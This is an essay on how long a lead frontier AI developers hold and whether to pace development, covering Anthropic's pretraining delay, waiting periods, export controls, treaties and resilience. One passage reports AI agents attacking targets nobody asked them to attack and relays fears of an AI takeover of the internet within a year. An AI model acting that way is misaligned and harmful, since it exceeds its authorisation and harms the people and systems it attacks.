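Anthropic, a leading developer, has put the argument into practice. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage that produces a base model. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

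Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. For Anthropic, the competitor most likely to benefit from the delay is therefore another American company.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measured the same delay differently. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group's modelling indicates the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic has put off one training run but has not stopped its research, so most of the work that leads to stronger models continues.

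If the estimate is right, the delay sets Anthropic back by a few days of progress, not the 42 in the worked example, and gives the rest of the world only a few more days to prepare. Six weeks of security work before the model exists could still preserve more of the lead than the delay uses up, if the work succeeds, because a rival that stole the new model's weights would erase the lead in that capability at once. Outsiders cannot check whether the work succeeds, and they cannot easily tell how much progress Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to other work anyway.

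In the same essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put both into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to one model after another. It is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland's estimates for other milestones are similar in size, but they come from the same forecasting model, so they are not independent support.

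In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, published that September, Amodei (2026) wrote that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is much shorter, at about a third of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow down very slightly when the only safe course is to stop.

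### Making the lead longer

One response to short leads is to lengthen them and spend part of the extra time on safety, a plan Amodei described to ChinaTalk in early 2025. If the United States and China are level at every stage, he argued, neither can stop without falling behind, however worried it is. If the United States is two years ahead, it can spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up, but that leaves less time for care. Export controls lengthen the lead by slowing the rival instead, so Amodei saw them as a way to have both the lead and the caution. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

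Six months is a quarter of a two-year lead but three quarters of an eight-month one, and it is longer than R1's whole lag, so the plan depends on first making the lead much longer than it has been. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the American government might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the gaps in the chip controls and disrupted distillation. The company also expected a lead of that size to make it easier to engage Chinese experts and officials on safety, and feared that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly.

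The growth rates that Epoch AI and others have estimated allow a rough check. If the computing used for frontier models grows fivefold a year and the computing needed for a fixed capability falls fourfold, a follower with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power lags by

ln *k* / ln 20 years

Anthropic cites a study projecting that the United States will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightens the controls. That gives a lag of nearly ten months. A 12-month lead would need a 20-fold advantage, and a 24-month lead a 400-fold one. The formula assumes that the follower learns every new method at once and that a country's total computing power is a fair guide to the size of its largest training runs, so the true lag could be longer or shorter. Still, chips alone probably would not produce the lead that Anthropic hopes for. Much of it would have to come from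 stopping distillation and keeping new methods secret, and DeepSeek showed with R1 how quickly a method can become public.

Even with a longer lead over China, American companies would still be racing one another. Amodei answers that one law can bind all of them, while nothing comparable binds two rival states. His November 2026 proposals therefore include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies.

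### Agreement between states

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same short leads. Lifland argues that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so even using all of it to slow down would not be enough, and China would probably have to slow down too. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. It would have American companies resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

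In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate pause, and argued that the world currently has no means of carrying one out.

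Amodei was sceptical about an agreement when he spoke to ChinaTalk. He had heard that American delegations found little interest on the Chinese side, and he guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer. He thought only compelling evidence of a threat to every country would persuade two rival powers to hold back. By September 2026 he had made coordination with China the last step of his three-step plan, and that month the White House moved towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would give the two governments a channel to build on, though it would fall far short of a verified limit on training.

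Inspectors verifying an agreement might well notice the very large data centres that developers need for the newest models. They would have much more trouble noticing a run like R1's, which took 512 chips for under 12 days once the base model existed. An agreement is therefore more promising for slowing frontier development than for stopping followers from reproducing what the leaders have already published or sold.

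### Preparing for capable models everywhere

If followers will catch up anyway, a third option is to make society harder to damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on making every model safe or keeping dangerous ones from people who would misuse them. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and want it to become central. Unlike the other plans, this one does not fail if someone misjudges the lead by six months.

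A leader can also use its lead to make others more resilient to the models that follow. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding security flaws. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those fixes will remain after Anthropic's lead has gone. If a comparable open-weight model appears some months later, attackers who use it will find fewer flaws in Firefox.

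Software suits this approach unusually well because its makers can send a fix to millions of users in days. Defences against a new disease take much longer to build, so a few months' warning would achieve less. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they object to treating slower progress as the main way to keep society safe.

### Whether the danger lies with the leaders

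All these plans treat the follower as at least part of the problem, but R1 can also support the view that followers are the smaller worry. DeepSeek reached a level that OpenAI had already reached, tested and sold, so the world had had months to see what o1's capabilities involved before an open model matched them. New dangers are most likely to appear at whichever company is furthest ahead, and a longer lead would not protect anyone from them.

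Events in 2026 have made this view more persuasive. Amodei based his September essay partly on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He acknowledged that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. The OpenAI swarm did minimal damage, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable one that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet. By his own figures, Chinese developers take about that long to catch up, so a leader's agents could cause such a disaster before any follower had the means.

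Some people who know the leading companies well go further. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Anyone who agrees with them would question whether the leader is careful at all.

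The case for relying on a lead is strongest for accidents and loss of control, where the danger comes from the most capable systems. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a criminal needs only a cheap model that is capable enough and complies with harmful requests, even if better models exist. Without its filter, R1 complied with such requests much more often than o1. The danger of misuse therefore depends on when the first poorly protected model becomes capable enough, and a follower may well release that model.

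### Whether defending a lead feeds the race

A developer that tries to stay ahead for the sake of safety also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei concedes part of this in his November essay. Anthropic aims for what he calls a race to the top, in which it sets an example of responsible practice and other companies follow because they compete for the same staff and customers. He writes that this works better for the company in front, but that being in front "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one to improve safety practices and one to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, which makes this a poor trade-off, and points out that by Amodei's account a company can set an example from second place.

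Alarm about Anthropic's Mythos reportedly prompted DeepSeek to raise outside money, which gives the objection some support. One unconfirmed report about one company does not show how strong the effect is in general. But the critics would predict this reaction, and a leader that counts on keeping its lead has to allow for it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who sets the pace of AI development more than to the pace itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. He thinks a company in that position should not decide how fast everyone goes.

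Anthropic's defence is that stopping alone would achieve little. In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes the company at second hand as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not bring about the wider deliberation that is missing. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the same idea with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves fast and only a 60% chance when someone else does, then stopping and letting someone else take the lead lowers that chance by 20 percentage points.

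That calculation assumes both chances are fixed, which the critics dispute. If Anthropic's presence at the front makes every company move faster and take less care, the choice is between an 80% chance with Anthropic leading a fast race and an unknown chance in a slower race without it. Anthropic's case then holds only if the unknown chance is below 80%, and nobody has measured it.
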